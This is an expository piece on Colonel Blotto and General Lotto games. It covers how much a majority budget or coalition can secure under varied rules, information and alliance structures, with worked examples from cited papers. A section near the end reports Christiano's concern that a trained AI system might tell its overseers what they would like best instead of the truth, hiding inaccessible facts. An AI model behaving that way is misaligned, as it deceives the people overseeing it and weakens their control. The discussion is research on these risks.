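Paarporn and Marden consider General Lotto an accurate approximation to Blotto from about ten battlefields upwards. This is true when the budgets are not too unequal, but with 90 units against 10 on ten battlefields, the approximation gives the smaller side 5.6 percent, nearly three times its real share. The following example shows where the two games' results start to differ, with ten battlefields and 10 units for the smaller side throughout.

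| Larger budget | Smaller side's share in Blotto | Smaller side's share in General Lotto |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 50 | 10% | 10% |
| 70 | 6% | 7.1% |
| 90 | 2% | 5.6% |
| 94 | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| 98 | 1% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 0 | 5% |

The rows for 94 and 98 fall in the narrow range between 1/n and 1/(n − 1), where Paarporn and Marden describe the smaller side's share as piecewise constant, with infinitely many jumps. A short calculation gives the sizes of these jumps.

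With 98 units, the larger side can put 10 on nine battlefields and 8 on the tenth, chosen at random. The smaller side has to bid more than 8 to win the weakest battlefield, and it has enough units for only one such bid. It picks the right battlefield one time in ten and wins 0.1 of a battlefield on average. It can guarantee at least that average by putting all 10 units on a random battlefield, because the larger side doesn't have enough units to put 10 on every one. Its share is therefore exactly 1 percent. The share would be the same if the larger side had 96 or 99 units, since winning the weakest battlefield would still take more than half of the smaller side's budget.

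With 94 units, the weak spot could hold as little as 4 units, and the smaller side could make two bids above that. The larger side therefore picks two battlefields at random and puts 4 and 10, 7 and 7, or 10 and 4 on them, with equal probabilities, and 10 on each of the other eight. On a picked battlefield, a bid of just over 4 wins in one of the three cases and a bid of just over 7 wins in two. With ten units, the smaller side can get at most two winning cases in total, either with two bids of 5 or with one of 10. It therefore wins at most 2/10 × 2/3 of a battlefield on average, or 1.3 percent of the prize. It can secure this by picking two battlefields at random and putting 10 and 0, 5 and 5, or 0 and 10 on them.

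The general rule is as follows. Subtract n − 1 times the smaller budget from the larger budget, and let k be the number of whole times the remainder fits into the smaller budget. The smaller side's share is then 2k/((k + 1)n²). (For 98 units the remainder is 8 and k is 1, and for 94 it is 4 and k is 2.)

If one or two battlefields hold most of the value, formulas like these are not available in general. Bichler and Ghosh show that solving the game by computer with bids restricted to a fine grid, such as hundredths of a unit, can produce strategies far from equilibrium in the original game. In one of their examples, with two battlefields, an equilibrium on the grid lets one side gain 1/12 of the total value by bidding slightly off the grid, no matter how fine the grid is. Their algorithm tracks which combinations of ties and narrow wins each side's budget allows. For any budgets and battlefield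 values, it finds strategies such that neither side can gain more than a chosen small amount by switching to another.

### Sharing each battlefield in proportion to spending

The majority's extra share comes from the rule that the highest bid takes the whole battlefield. Suppose instead that spending 6 units against the other side's 4 gives a side 60 percent of that battlefield, or a 60 percent chance of winning it. Kovenock and Roberson report Lawrence Friedman's 1958 solution, in which both sides divide their budgets over the battlefields in proportion to the battlefields' values. Each side's share of the prize then equals its share of the combined budget, so a majority with 60 percent of the budget gets 60 percent of the prize.

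Neither side needs to randomise under this rule. If the larger side puts 6 units on each of ten battlefields and the smaller side knows it, the smaller side still can't do better than putting 4 on each. Each additional unit on a battlefield is worth less than the one before, so moving a unit would lose more on one battlefield than it gained on another. A side that can't keep its plans secret loses nothing as a result, but under the highest-bid rule it could lose most of the prize.

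In real contests the larger spender may have an even smaller edge than this rule gives it, because luck or quality also matters. A common model replaces each side's spending with its square root before calculating the shares. With equal battlefields, both sides still spread their units evenly, but 60 percent of the budget wins only 55 percent of the prize. So whether a majority gets more or less than its proportional share depends on how strongly a small difference in spending affects who wins.

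### Giving the whole prize to whoever wins most battlefields

In an election, winning a majority of the districts may be all that counts. Paarporn and Marden note that researchers have found analytical equilibria under this rule only for contests with three battlefields. Some of what a larger budget can secure is still easy to calculate.

With 60 units against 40 on three battlefields, the larger side can put 20 on each. To win two of them, the smaller side would need more than 20 units on each, and it has only 40 in total. The larger side therefore takes the entire prize, although it would get only two thirds if each battlefield counted separately. It doesn't need to randomise, because this allocation works even if the smaller side knows it in advance.

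For a larger odd number n of battlefields, the larger side can safely spread its units evenly if the smaller side can't outbid it on (n + 1)/2 of them. This holds when b is at most (n + 1)/(2n), which falls toward one half as n grows. A side with at least two thirds of the total budget can therefore guarantee itself the whole prize, whatever the number of battlefields.

A side with between half and two thirds of the total budget can guarantee a win only when there are few battlefields, but its probability of winning rises as their number grows. Suppose it has 60 units against 40 and uses the pairing strategy from before. The smaller side wins a third of the battlefields on average and needs half of them to avoid losing. Because the pairs are independent of one another, this becomes very unlikely when there are many battlefields. With 200, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, puts the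 probability below 0.4 percent. The same reasoning applies to any majority of the budget, though with a narrower majority it takes more battlefields to make a win as likely. The stakes are higher for both sides because each now gets everything or nothing, but with many battlefields the smaller side nearly always gets nothing.

A majority is much worse off if it has to win every battlefield while its opponent needs only one, as when a defender's whole system fails if an attacker gets in anywhere. Paarporn and Marden solve this game for budgets that have to hold only on average. With n battlefields, the defender does as well as it would in an ordinary General Lotto game where the attacker's budget was n times as large. The defender puts the same random amount on every battlefield, and the attacker puts everything on one chosen at random.

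The attacker in these contests needs to succeed at only one target. With ten targets, a defender with 60 percent of the total budget keeps the system safe only 7.5 percent of the time. Even a defender with 90 percent, nine times the attacker's budget, succeeds only 45 percent of the time. An attacker with 60 percent of the budget breaks in 96.7 percent of the time.

### When unspent units keep their value

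The results so far assume that unspent units are worthless, which is reasonable for troops with no other task but not for money. Roberson and Kvasov give research races, lobbying and litigation as examples of contests in which a competitor can keep what it doesn't spend. They solve a version of Blotto in which each side's payoff is the value of the battlefields it wins minus the units it uses. The payoffs no longer add up to a fixed total, so this is not a unit-sum game.

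If the battlefields are valuable enough, nothing changes, because both sides want to spend everything anyway. For 60 units against 40 on ten battlefields, the threshold is 18 units per battlefield, which is the value a battlefield had for the larger side in the auction. Below 18, the larger side is better off keeping some of its units. The table shows the results of this game's formulas for several battlefield values.

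| Value of each battlefield, in units | Larger side spends | Smaller side spends | Battlefields the larger side wins on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 or more | 60 | 40 | 6.7 |
| 12 | 49 | 40 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 5 |

When a battlefield is worth 8 units or less, the majority wins no more battlefields than the minority. The two sides spend as much as the battlefields are worth, so neither profits from the contest. The majority keeps the units it doesn't spend, so it is no worse off than the minority. A majority therefore wins a larger share in Blotto only if the prize is large compared with the budgets, or if the budgets have no other use.

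Letting unspent units keep their value also matters when one side has far more units. With 120 units against 10 on ten battlefields, the larger side wins every battlefield in an ordinary Blotto game. If unspent units keep their value and each battlefield is worth 100, Roberson and Kvasov's formulas imply that the larger side uses 95 units on average and the smaller side uses 5. The larger side could still guarantee winning every battlefield by putting 10 units on each, using 100 in total. But if it always did so, the smaller side would stop bidding, and the larger side would be wasting most of the units it used. In equilibrium, the larger side uses slightly fewer than 100 units on average, and the smaller side sometimes bids.

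The total is also not fixed if the two sides value the battlefields differently. If one side cares mainly about the first five battlefields and the other mainly about the last five, both can get more than half of what they want. Kovenock and Roberson solve General Lotto for this case and find that it can have several equilibria with different payoffs.

The auction prices are again the reason. Which side bids more aggressively on a battlefield depends on how much each side values it relative to how scarce that side's units are, and more than one pair of prices can be consistent with the two budgets. Both sides may spend more in one equilibrium than in another on the battlefields that one side values most relative to its rival. That side then wins less on those battlefields despite spending more, because competition there is fiercer. What the majority gets therefore depends on which equilibrium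 the two sides end up in, as well as on the budgets and battlefield values.

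## How the result depends on who sees whose allocation

The Blotto results so far assume that neither side sees the other's allocation before choosing its own. If one side does, a larger side with 60 freely divisible units against 40 on ten battlefields can win as few as four battlefields or as many as all ten, depending on which side that is.

If neither side sees the other's allocation, the larger side wins an average of 6⅔ of the ten battlefields. If it sees the smaller side's allocation first, it wins all ten by putting slightly more than the smaller side on each, which takes just over 40 units in total.

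Now suppose the smaller side sees the larger side's allocation before choosing its own, and the larger side has put 6 units on each battlefield. The smaller side can win six battlefields with a little over 36 units. To win a seventh, it would need more than 42 in total, which is more than it has, so the larger side keeps four.

No other allocation keeps more. However the larger side divides its 60 units, its six most thinly held battlefields contain at most 36 units in total, and the smaller side can outbid it on all six. Randomising doesn't help, because the smaller side sees the result of the draw, and every possible result loses at least six battlefields. (With whole units, the larger side keeps five, because outbidding 6 units then takes 7.)

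With many battlefields, a smaller side that sees the larger side's full allocation wins a share of about b, the ratio of its budget to the larger side's. When neither side sees the other's allocation, the smaller side wins only b/2, because some of its bids lose and others are higher than necessary. Each unit it bids then wins a twelfth of a battlefield on average, compared with about a sixth when it can see the larger side's even split and waste nothing. A majority whose rival sees its full allocation therefore needs about two thirds of the combined budget to keep half the prize.

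### Seeing some of the battlefields

Real scouting usually reveals only part of an allocation. *General Lotto Games with Scouts* (Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf, 2024) studies such a problem, posed by the Dutch ministry of defence, in which a drone spots troops on their way to a battlefield. In the paper's game, one side has a probability u of learning its rival's bid on a battlefield before making its own. Each side has to stay within its budget only on average, and the scouting side wins ties. When the scouting side sees a bid, it should either match that bid exactly or bid nothing, since any other bid wastes units.

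Suppose the side with 40 units can see the larger side's allocation on a third of the ten battlefields. The larger side has 20 units there on average, so the smaller side spends 20 to match them and wins those 3⅓ battlefields. It has 20 units left for the other 6⅔, where the larger side has 40. These form an ordinary contest with a budget ratio of one half, in which the smaller side wins a quarter of the battlefields, or 1⅔. Each side therefore wins five battlefields in total.

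The formulas that Brethouwer and colleagues derive give the following shares for the majority.

| Majority's part of the total budget | Neither side sees | Smaller side sees a third | Smaller side sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59.1% | 42.4% | 18.2% |
| 60% | 66.7% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The last two columns agree from 75 percent upwards because scouting no longer helps once u reaches b. At that point the larger side stops randomising and puts the same amount on every battlefield. The scouts then have nothing to discover, and the smaller side has enough to match only a fraction b of the bids.

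The smaller side takes more risks when the larger side can see part of its allocation. If the larger side, which has 60 units, sees the smaller side's bids on half the battlefields, the larger side's share rises from 66.7 to 87.5 percent. The smaller side's best reply is to bid on half the battlefields instead of two thirds, with bids of up to 16 units instead of 12.

If battlefields differ in visibility, Brethouwer and colleagues can give only upper and lower bounds. Their upper bound on what a smaller, scouting side can win comes from a simple plan for the larger side. Relative to a battlefield's value, the larger side places twice as many units where the rival's chance of seeing them is above a threshold b as where it is below.

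### Placing units in public

A side may also have to place some units openly and keep others in reserve. Paarporn and Marden describe a rule under which units already in place count towards a side's later bid. They report that the General Lotto version has an exact solution when only one side has units in place. For example, suppose the side with 60 units spreads part of its budget evenly and openly over the ten battlefields.

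| Part of the larger side's budget in the open | Larger side's share |
|---|---|
| None | 66.7% |
| Half | 64.3% |
| Nine tenths | 53.6% |
| All | 33.3% |

In the second row, the larger side visibly places 3 units on each battlefield. It secretly adds nothing with probability 0.27 and otherwise a random amount of up to 8.2 units. A bid below 3 units can't win, and a higher one wins at most 1/11.2 of a battlefield per unit, so the smaller side's 40 units win at most 3.6 battlefields on average. Hiding even one tenth of the budget raises the larger side's share from a third to more than half.

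Moving first can be a bigger disadvantage when the contest continues after the initial placement. *HGFormer* (Lv and Lei, 2025) studies a game on a network in which the larger side places all its units first. The smaller side sees them and places its own, and then both sides move units between neighbouring battlefields over several rounds. Whoever loses a battlefield loses the units on it, the winner keeps all of its units, and the smaller side wins ties.

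Under these rules, if the larger side begins with 6 units on each of ten battlefields, the smaller side can take six battlefields at once. The larger side then has 24 units against 40 and is no longer the majority. It could save all 60 units by massing them on one battlefield, but it would start with the other nine lost. Lv and Lei train an AI system to play the smaller side against a larger side that follows a fixed rule for reinforcing its positions, so their experiments don't measure what a larger side could secure by playing well.

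At the other extreme, *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (2025) keeps allocations secret even during the fighting. Both sides divide their soldiers among the battlefields, then play a smaller game on each one without knowing how many soldiers their rival has there. The payoffs in each game depend on how many soldiers each side has on that battlefield.

### Knowing a strategy and seeing its result

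In all these examples, a side gains by seeing the allocation its rival actually drew. Knowing only the rival's mixed strategy helps much less. Against the dice plan, for example, the smaller side still wins at most 3⅓ battlefields.

To copy the minority's mixed strategy, the majority needs to know only the strategy, but to match the minority's allocation, it needs to know which allocation the minority drew. The majority might estimate the strategy from many earlier contests if the minority keeps using it, but it can't learn the current draw from them.

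If a majority copies an estimate of the outsiders' strategy, an error in the estimate lowers the expected share it can guarantee by at most the size of the error. In the earlier example with five players against two, both outsiders took action A with probability 0.7, and otherwise one took A and the other B. Suppose the five estimate these probabilities as 0.65 and 0.35 and copy those. If the outsiders used the estimated strategy, copying would hold them to a third of the prize. Their true strategy leads to different actions in only 5 percent of draws, and in those it can gain them at most the whole prize. The five therefore expect at least 66.7 − 5 = 61.7 percent. The same reasoning works for any copying majority.

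### A strategy that needs no observation

If everyone knows the rules and the relevant facts about the world, and each player has finitely many actions, the majority doesn't need to observe the minority. This follows from the copying argument and von Neumann's minimax theorem.

1. Treat the majority as one player and all the outsiders as another. They now play a finite two-player game for a fixed total.
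2. Whatever mixed strategy the outsiders commit to, the majority can copy it and expect at least q/(q + 1), where q is the number of complete groups of the outsiders' size that fit into the majority.
3. By the minimax theorem, the majority can ensure as much by committing first as it could by replying to the outsiders' best mixed strategy. Some single mixed strategy must therefore give it at least q/(q + 1) against every possible opponent, including one that knows the strategy.

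Paarporn and Marden call a strategy with such a guarantee a "security strategy". The copying argument shows that one exists but doesn't identify it, so the majority has to compute it.

Linear programming, the standard method, solves such games in a time that grows only moderately with the number of actions, but coalitions have very many joint actions. If 60 of 100 players form a coalition and each has ten actions, the coalition has 10⁶⁰ joint actions. Its total depends only on how many members take each action, so many of these joint actions are equivalent. Counting equivalent ones once still leaves about 57 billion possibilities for the majority and about two billion for the outsiders.

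The same two numbers count the ways to place 60 and 40 whole units on ten battlefields. Following Hart, Dziubiński explains that when the battlefields are equally valuable, each side can choose a list of ten amounts and assign them to the battlefields in random order without doing any worse. The larger side then has fewer than 200,000 lists to consider, and the smaller side has about 17,000.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues cite algorithms for whole-unit Blotto that run in time polynomial in the budgets and the number of battlefields. They also study a multiplayer variant in which a player either contests a battlefield or doesn't. Nobody knows an efficient way to sample from the exact equilibrium of this variant, but their algorithm can approximate an equilibrium to any desired accuracy. A close approximation would usually be enough for a majority that only needs a good guarantee. A majority that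 copies the minority's allocation avoids most of this work, since the minority has already done the calculation.

A majority that acts without observing allocations may also need more secrecy than one that copies them, because the strategy it computes can depend on a single random draw that all its members share.

### When the minority has private knowledge

The minimax argument fails if the outsiders know a relevant fact that the majority doesn't. For example, 100 players each name a whole number from 1 to 10,000, and those who name a hidden number split the prize. One player knows the number, while the other 99 form a coalition but know nothing about it.

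The 99 uninformed players do best by each naming a different number. The probability that one of them is right is 99/10,000, and that player then splits the prize with the informed player, so the coalition's expected share is 0.495 percent. If its members could copy the informed player's number, they would get 99 percent. Even 10,000 uninformed players, who could cover every number, would get only half.

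This example is consistent with Taylor's theorem, but it shows that the theorem's condition is very hard to meet. In her model, the informed player's strategy is to name one particular number, so anyone who knows the strategy also knows the secret. The 99 are more likely to know the rule "name the true number", which they can't carry out without knowing the number. If the number changes each round, seeing earlier rounds doesn't help them, because the informed player's choices look random. If they could see the current choice, they could all name the same number and take 99 percent.

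Private knowledge can also decide a Blotto contest. In a variant of the earlier example, 60 units again face 40 on ten battlefields, but only one battlefield, chosen at random, is worth anything.

- If both sides know which one, the larger side outbids the smaller there and takes the whole prize.
- If neither side knows, they play the ordinary contest, and the larger side expects two thirds.
- If only the smaller side knows, it puts all 40 units there. The larger side can put more than 40 on only one battlefield, so it wins one time in ten.

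In the last case, the majority's share falls to 10 percent, even though its budget is unchanged and, as before, it has seen none of its rival's allocation.

### Spying and circumstances

A minority might also gain such an advantage by spying. Taylor thinks large groups are easier to spy on, partly because more people can leak their secrets. If each member independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking, a secret shared by 90 members has a 60 percent chance of getting out, compared with just under 10 percent for a secret shared by ten.

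When 90 players copy ten outsiders, they form nine groups, each with its own secrets. Each leak then reveals less, though leaks are no rarer, because any of the 90 can still reveal a secret. In the game where three players each choose red or blue and the one who is alone on a colour wins, two allies who choose by flipping separate coins expect 2/3 of the prize. If the outsider learns the result of one coin and chooses the opposite colour, the allies' expected share falls to 1/2. If both allies had followed the same coin, the same leak would let the outsider take the whole prize.

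A majority that doesn't know it has a rival is especially vulnerable because it has no reason to hide or randomise its allocation.

Taylor's other caveat, that circumstances differ, makes it unclear what would count as a copy. Suppose one company grows by selling a new service to its existing customers. A competitor could sell the same service to those customers, who may not trust it, or to its own customers, who may be fewer. Both plans are copies in some sense, but either might work less well than the original.

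The copying proof applies only if actions are described generally enough that two groups could swap prospects by swapping actions. "Gain as many resources as possible" is general enough but doesn't specify what to do, while "Sell to these customers" is specific but not equally useful to everyone. Taylor's theorem doesn't guarantee that a suitable description exists between these two.

### Knowledge that people can't get from their own AI systems

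Even if a majority's AI systems have as much information as the minority's, the people who rely on them may be unable to use it. Christiano calls information *accessible* if people can check it themselves, or if a system that learns from checkable information also reports the information in question correctly. All other information is *inaccessible*. People can check what a bank statement shows, but checking who effectively controls the account is harder.

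Even if the strategy-stealing assumption is true and people have a plan as good as the AI system's, it helps them only if they can tell which plan it is. Similarly, if each of the 99 players had an adviser who knew the hidden number, the advice wouldn't help players who couldn't tell a true answer from a plausible false one.

Training may not remove this difficulty. Developers could reward a system for correct answers to questions they can check and for consistent, believable answers to the rest. Christiano worries that the system would learn to work out which answer its trainers would like best instead of answering the question itself. If capable, such a system would score at least as well as an honest one, since it could give the honest answer whenever that would score best.

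*Flexible influence* means resources or power whose holder can decide later what to use them for. Christiano points out that even if people asked their AI systems for this to avoid judging the distant future, they would still have to judge whether a plan really left them in a good position next year. This depends on who their allies are, which technologies matter and whether someone is manipulating them, and much of that may be inaccessible. He compares people in this situation to a company that makes every decision by tests of easily measured results. It would use up its customers' goodwill and let its software become unmaintainable, because the tests wouldn't measure either.

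A rival AI system could have an easier task than people, because it needs only some long-term goal whose progress it can judge. People need to know how well things are going by their own standards, and that information may be inaccessible. Christiano doesn't think this makes a majority's position hopeless. He calls his argument informal and suggests, among other possible solutions, that honesty might require less computation, since a strategic system has to work out the truth before deciding what to say. One commenter doubts that the difference is large, because an honest system also has to decide which true statements to make, how precisely and with what caveats.

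## When the majority consists of separate agents

The Blotto results treat the majority as one player with one budget. If it consists of several agents, they may be unable to merge their units into a single bid, and they may not all want the same thing. Separate budgets often weaken a coalition only slightly, but conflicting aims can weaken it badly or prevent it from forming.

### Three agents on three battlefields

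In a small case of the variant where players either contest a battlefield or don't, three agents each place one unit on one of three equally valuable battlefields. Agents who choose the same battlefield share it equally, and all three share a battlefield that nobody chooses. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that such games have only one equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. In that equilibrium, each of the three agents chooses a battlefield at random and expects a third of the total value.

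Now suppose two of the agents are allies and count their winnings together. Their share depends on where the three units end up.

| Position | Allies' share |
|---|---|
| All three agents on one battlefield | 2/3 |
| Allies together, outsider elsewhere | 5/9 |
| Allies apart, outsider with one of them | 13/18 |
| All three agents on different battlefields | 2/3 |

In the third row, for instance, one ally has a battlefield to itself (1/3), the other shares one with the outsider (1/6), and the two allies together get two thirds of the empty battlefield (2/9).

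If the outsider chooses at random, the allies' average share depends on how they coordinate:

- If they always choose the same battlefield, the outsider joins them a third of the time. They expect 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 5/9 = 16/27.
- If they always choose different battlefields, the outsider joins one of them two thirds of the time. They expect 2/3 × 13/18 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 19/27.
- If they copy the outsider independently, they coincide a third of the time. They expect 1/3 × 16/27 + 2/3 × 19/27 = 18/27.

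The copying theorem guarantees a majority of two against one at least 18/27, or two thirds. The value of the game is 19/27. Allies who pick two different battlefields at random get this much whatever the outsider does, and an outsider who chooses at random keeps them from getting more.

Identical copies do worse than independent ones because they choose the same battlefield more often. When the allies share a battlefield, their two units win only what one would have won, unless the outsider is there too. The outsider does best, winning 4/9 of the prize, when the allies are together and it is elsewhere. This happens two thirds of the time if the allies always choose the same battlefield, as two copies of a program would if they used the same random numbers. It happens two ninths of the time if they choose independently, and never if they always choose different battlefields.

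The best plan requires both allies to know which two battlefields they have drawn while the outsider does not. They can do almost as well without a shared secret if one ally publicly commits to the third battlefield and the other privately tosses a coin to choose between the first two. The outsider's best reply is to pick one of those two, which leaves the allies with 25/36 of the prize, or 69.4 percent, compared with 70.4 percent under the best plan. Most of the benefit of coordination here comes from agreeing to choose different battlefields.

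### Separate budgets in a Blotto contest

The same is true in many larger contests. In multiplayer Blotto, the highest single bid wins a battlefield, so allies who bid on the same one waste units. Boix-Adserà and colleagues find equilibria in which each of k players with equal budgets expects 1/k of the total value.

Suppose three players have 30 units each and compete over 12 equal battlefields. To win a battlefield, a player now has to outbid both rivals. In equilibrium, each player's bid on a battlefield is distributed as 7.5u², where u is uniformly random between 0 and 1. A bid of x then beats one rival with probability √(x/7.5), and both with probability x/7.5. Each unit therefore wins at most 1/7.5 of a battlefield on average, wherever a player puts it, and 30 units win four battlefields.

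The player still has to make the 12 bids add up to 30. In a method from Boix-Adserà and colleagues, the player divides the battlefields into three groups of four and picks a random point on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. The squares of the point's three coordinates add up to 1, and each has the same distribution as u². The player multiplies each square by 7.5 and bids the first result on every battlefield in the first group, the second in the second group, and the third in the third group. The total is always 4 × 7.5, or 30.

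Their construction for k players requires battlefields that can be sorted into k groups of equal total value. If the battlefields are all worth the same, their number must be a multiple of k. For three players, they need only the weaker condition that no battlefield is worth more than a third of the total. They leave open the case of four or more players with an arbitrary number of equal battlefields.

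In the example's equilibrium, any two players together win eight of the 12 battlefields, their proportional share. No player can gain by deviating alone, but two allies can do better by dividing the battlefields between them. Each ally takes six battlefields, groups them into three pairs and divides 10 units at random between the two battlefields in each pair. The outsider then wins at most a tenth of a battlefield on average for each unit it spends, or at most three battlefields with its 30 units. The allies secure the other nine, or 75 percent, which is as much as a single player with 60 units could secure against 30.

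The allies don't need joint bids or a shared secret for this. They can announce who is responsible for which battlefields, as long as each keeps its own random splits private. The plan also works for the earlier coalition of three players with 20 units each against two opponents with 20 each. On 12 battlefields, each ally takes four, groups them into two pairs, and randomly splits 10 units within each pair. The coalition secures eight battlefields, the same two thirds that a pooled budget of 60 secures against 40.

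Pooling matters more when winning takes larger bids than any one ally can make. Suppose three allies with 10 units each compete against a single opponent with 25 over three battlefields. The allies are a majority of the players and hold a majority of the budget. The opponent puts 12.5 units on each of two battlefields and wins both, because no ally can bid more than 10. The allies get a third of the prize. If they could combine their 30 units freely, they could secure 58 percent.

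### Unequal budgets

The equilibria are largely unknown when there are three or more players with unequal budgets. The theorems of Boix-Adserà and colleagues all assume equal budgets. *Nash Equilibria of The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game on Arbitrary Measure Spaces* (Jayanti, 2021) also assumes equal budgets when it derives equilibria for contests over continuous areas, such as mobile networks competing for coverage of a country.

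In their survey, Kovenock and Roberson report some equilibria in which players split into groups that contest separate sets of battlefields, including one type with unequal budgets. It is easy to construct an example with four players who have 40, 40, 20 and 20 units. The two larger players contest eight battlefields and the two smaller ones contest another four. Each player bids between 0 and 10 units on each of their group's battlefields, with every amount equally likely. A bid of x there wins with probability x/10. On the other group's battlefields, the same bid would have to beat two rivals and would win with probability (x/10)², which is never higher. So no player gains by bidding on the other group's battlefields, and each gets a share proportional to their budget. Other arrangements of the same players may also be equilibria, with different shares.

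If players share each battlefield in proportion to their spending, unequal budgets cause no difficulty. Kovenock and Roberson note that Friedman's solution holds for any number of players, so allies neither gain nor lose by pooling their budgets.

These gaps concern what players get when they act separately. A coalition's guaranteed share is easier to bound, because the guarantee must hold even if all the outsiders act as one opponent. The two-player solution therefore gives an upper limit on that share, and the coalition can often reach it by dividing up the battlefields.

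### Allies on separate fronts

So far, the members of a coalition have cared only about their combined winnings. Kovenock and Roberson (2008), in *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances*, instead study two players who fight a common enemy on separate fronts, where each player cares only about its own front. Each front is a separate Blotto contest. Before the fighting, one player may give units to the other. The enemy sees any transfer and then divides its budget between the fronts.

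Suppose two allies with 60 units between them face an enemy with 40 on two equally valuable fronts, each with many battlefields. One ally has 55 units on the first front, and the other has only 5 on the second. Each enemy unit sent to the first front wins 1/110 of it. Enemy units win more on the second front at first, but the return on each additional unit falls once they outnumber the 5 defenders. The enemy therefore sends 16.6 units to the second front, where the return has then fallen to 1/110, and the other 23.4 to the first.

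The allies win 78.7 percent of the first front and 15.1 percent of the second, or 46.9 percent of the total. They have 60 percent of the budget but get less than half of the prize because most of their units are in the wrong place.

A gift from the richer ally to the poorer one changes the result as follows.

| Units given | Enemy units facing the richer ally | Richer ally wins | Poorer ally wins | Share of both fronts |
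|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.4 | 78.7% | 15.1% | 46.9% |
| 5 | 17.6 | 82.4% | 22.4% | 52.4% |
| 15 | 11.7 | 85.4% | 35.4% | 60.4% |
| 24 | 10.0 | 83.8% | 48.4% | 66.1% |

After giving 15 units to the other ally, the richer ally has 40 units left instead of 55, but it faces only half as many enemy units as before. The enemy now needs more units to win as much against the other ally, so it moves them from the richer ally's front. Both allies gain, although neither cares what happens to the other.

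If the enemy had to divide its budget before the gift or at the same time, the giver would only weaken itself. Kovenock and Roberson think it plausible that the enemy can respond to the gift, since transfers between countries are often public and take time. They suggest that their model may help explain American aid to the Soviet Union under the Lend-Lease Act of 1941, estimated at 9 to 11 billion dollars. Some historical accounts suggest that the United States did not expect repayment.

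Whether a gift can help both allies depends on how unequal they are. When the fronts are equally valuable and the enemy outnumbers the poorer ally but not the richer one, a suitable gift exists if

(allies' combined budget)/(enemy's budget) > 2 × √(poorer ally's budget/richer ally's budget).

In the example, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 0.6. With the same totals, the two sides become equal when the richer ally has 38.4 units and the poorer one has 21.6. If the enemy can outnumber both allies on their own fronts, the poorer ally must have less than about 17 percent of the richer one's budget.

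If the allies can't make a binding agreement about how to divide their winnings, the richer one does best by giving 16.6 units, which leaves it with 38.4. But their combined share would keep rising until each had 30 units, when it would reach the two thirds that a pooled budget secures. Kovenock and Roberson show that with such an agreement, the allies would always match their budgets to the values of their fronts. *Battlefield Transfers in Coalitional Blotto Games* (2023) models a game in which an ally can hand over part of its front together with part of its budget, but again only if both allies benefit.

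An ally can also gain at the other's expense. Paarporn and Marden report that an ally in this game never gains by publicly discarding some of its units, but can gain by surrendering part of its front to the enemy. Suppose the enemy has 40 units, one ally has 45 units and a front worth 100 points, and the other ally has 5 units and a front worth 12. The enemy sends 5.2 units to the 12-point front, where the ally wins 5.8 points.

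If that ally first surrenders 1 of its 12 points, an enemy unit can win at most 1.1 points on what remains, compared with 1.11 on the larger front, so the enemy sends all its units there. The ally that made the concession keeps 11 points, nearly twice what it had before, while the other drops from 61.3 to 55.6. Together they lose about half a point, so a coalition that counted its winnings jointly would not make this concession, but an ally acting for itself would.

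### Why members defect

Giving units to an ally leaves little room for betrayal, because the giver hands them over before the fighting and expects nothing back. Agreements about how to divide the winnings break down more easily.

In the three-agent example, two allies who share their 19/27 equally get 19/54 each, leaving the outsider with 16/54. The outsider can offer one of them a new alliance in which that agent gets 20/54 and the outsider gets 18/54, so both would be better off. The deserted ally, now down to 16/54, can then make a similar offer.

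No division of the prize would end this. Any pair can secure 38/54 of the prize, but each agent belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so the average pair holds only 36/54 under any division. At least one pair can therefore always do better by breaking away. Game theorists say that such a game has an empty *core*, which is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by acting alone.

Suppose any coalition of M players in a symmetric unit-sum game with n players can secure more than M/n of the prize. However the players divide the prize, coalitions of that size hold M/n on average, so at least one of them holds less than it could secure. Therefore, if a majority can secure more than its proportional share, no agreement is safe from a better offer.

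A majority that secures less isn't necessarily safer from splitting. In the game where the rarer colour wins, three of five players can secure half the prize, or a sixth each if they share equally. But two of them can drop the third, take one colour each and still secure half, which gives them a quarter each. The third player has nothing to bargain with because it adds nothing to what the coalition can secure.

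### Coalitions that can last

These examples assume that agents accept any better offer without considering how long the new alliance will last. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) study agents who look ahead. Each has a known amount of power, and a group with more than half of the total can expel everyone else. A majority within the remaining group can then do the same, and this continues until nobody wants to expel anyone. The survivors divide the prize in proportion to their power. Agents can't make binding promises about the future, and those who have been expelled can't return.

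A ruling coalition must therefore have enough power to defeat everyone else and be *self-enforcing*, meaning that no smaller group within it is both able to take over and stable enough to last afterwards.

Suppose A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5. A and B could expel C, since their combined power is 7. But B would then be stronger than A and would expel A in turn. A foresees this and refuses to join. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason. The three stay together because no agent can defeat the other two alone, and no pair that expelled the third would last.

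Adding D, with a power of 10, brings the total to 22. D and C together have 15 of that, or 68 percent, and could take everything. But C won't join, because D would then expel C. D could also expel two partners, since any two of A, B and C have at most 9 between them. A, B and C have 12 together, and their coalition is stable, so they expel D. D gets nothing despite being the most powerful agent, and A, B and C get 3/12, 4/12 and 5/12 of the prize.

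D could do better by giving up some of its power. Acemoglu and colleagues remark that agents may want to give up their weapons to make themselves acceptable as partners. If D could permanently reduce its power to 4.5, a coalition of A, B and D would be stable, with a total power of 11.5. A and B would prefer it to their coalition with C, which has a total power of 12, because their shares would be slightly larger. D's share would rise from nothing to 39 percent. Giving up power helps D here because it reassures potential partners. In coalitional Blotto, throwing away units never helps an ally, since its weakness invites attack.

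Acemoglu and colleagues find that when members have nearly equal power, a coalition can last only if its size is one less than a power of two (1, 3, 7, 15 and so on). A coalition of four can't last because three members can expel the fourth and then stay together. A coalition of seven can last because any majority that could expel the rest would have four, five or six members, and none of those sizes is stable.

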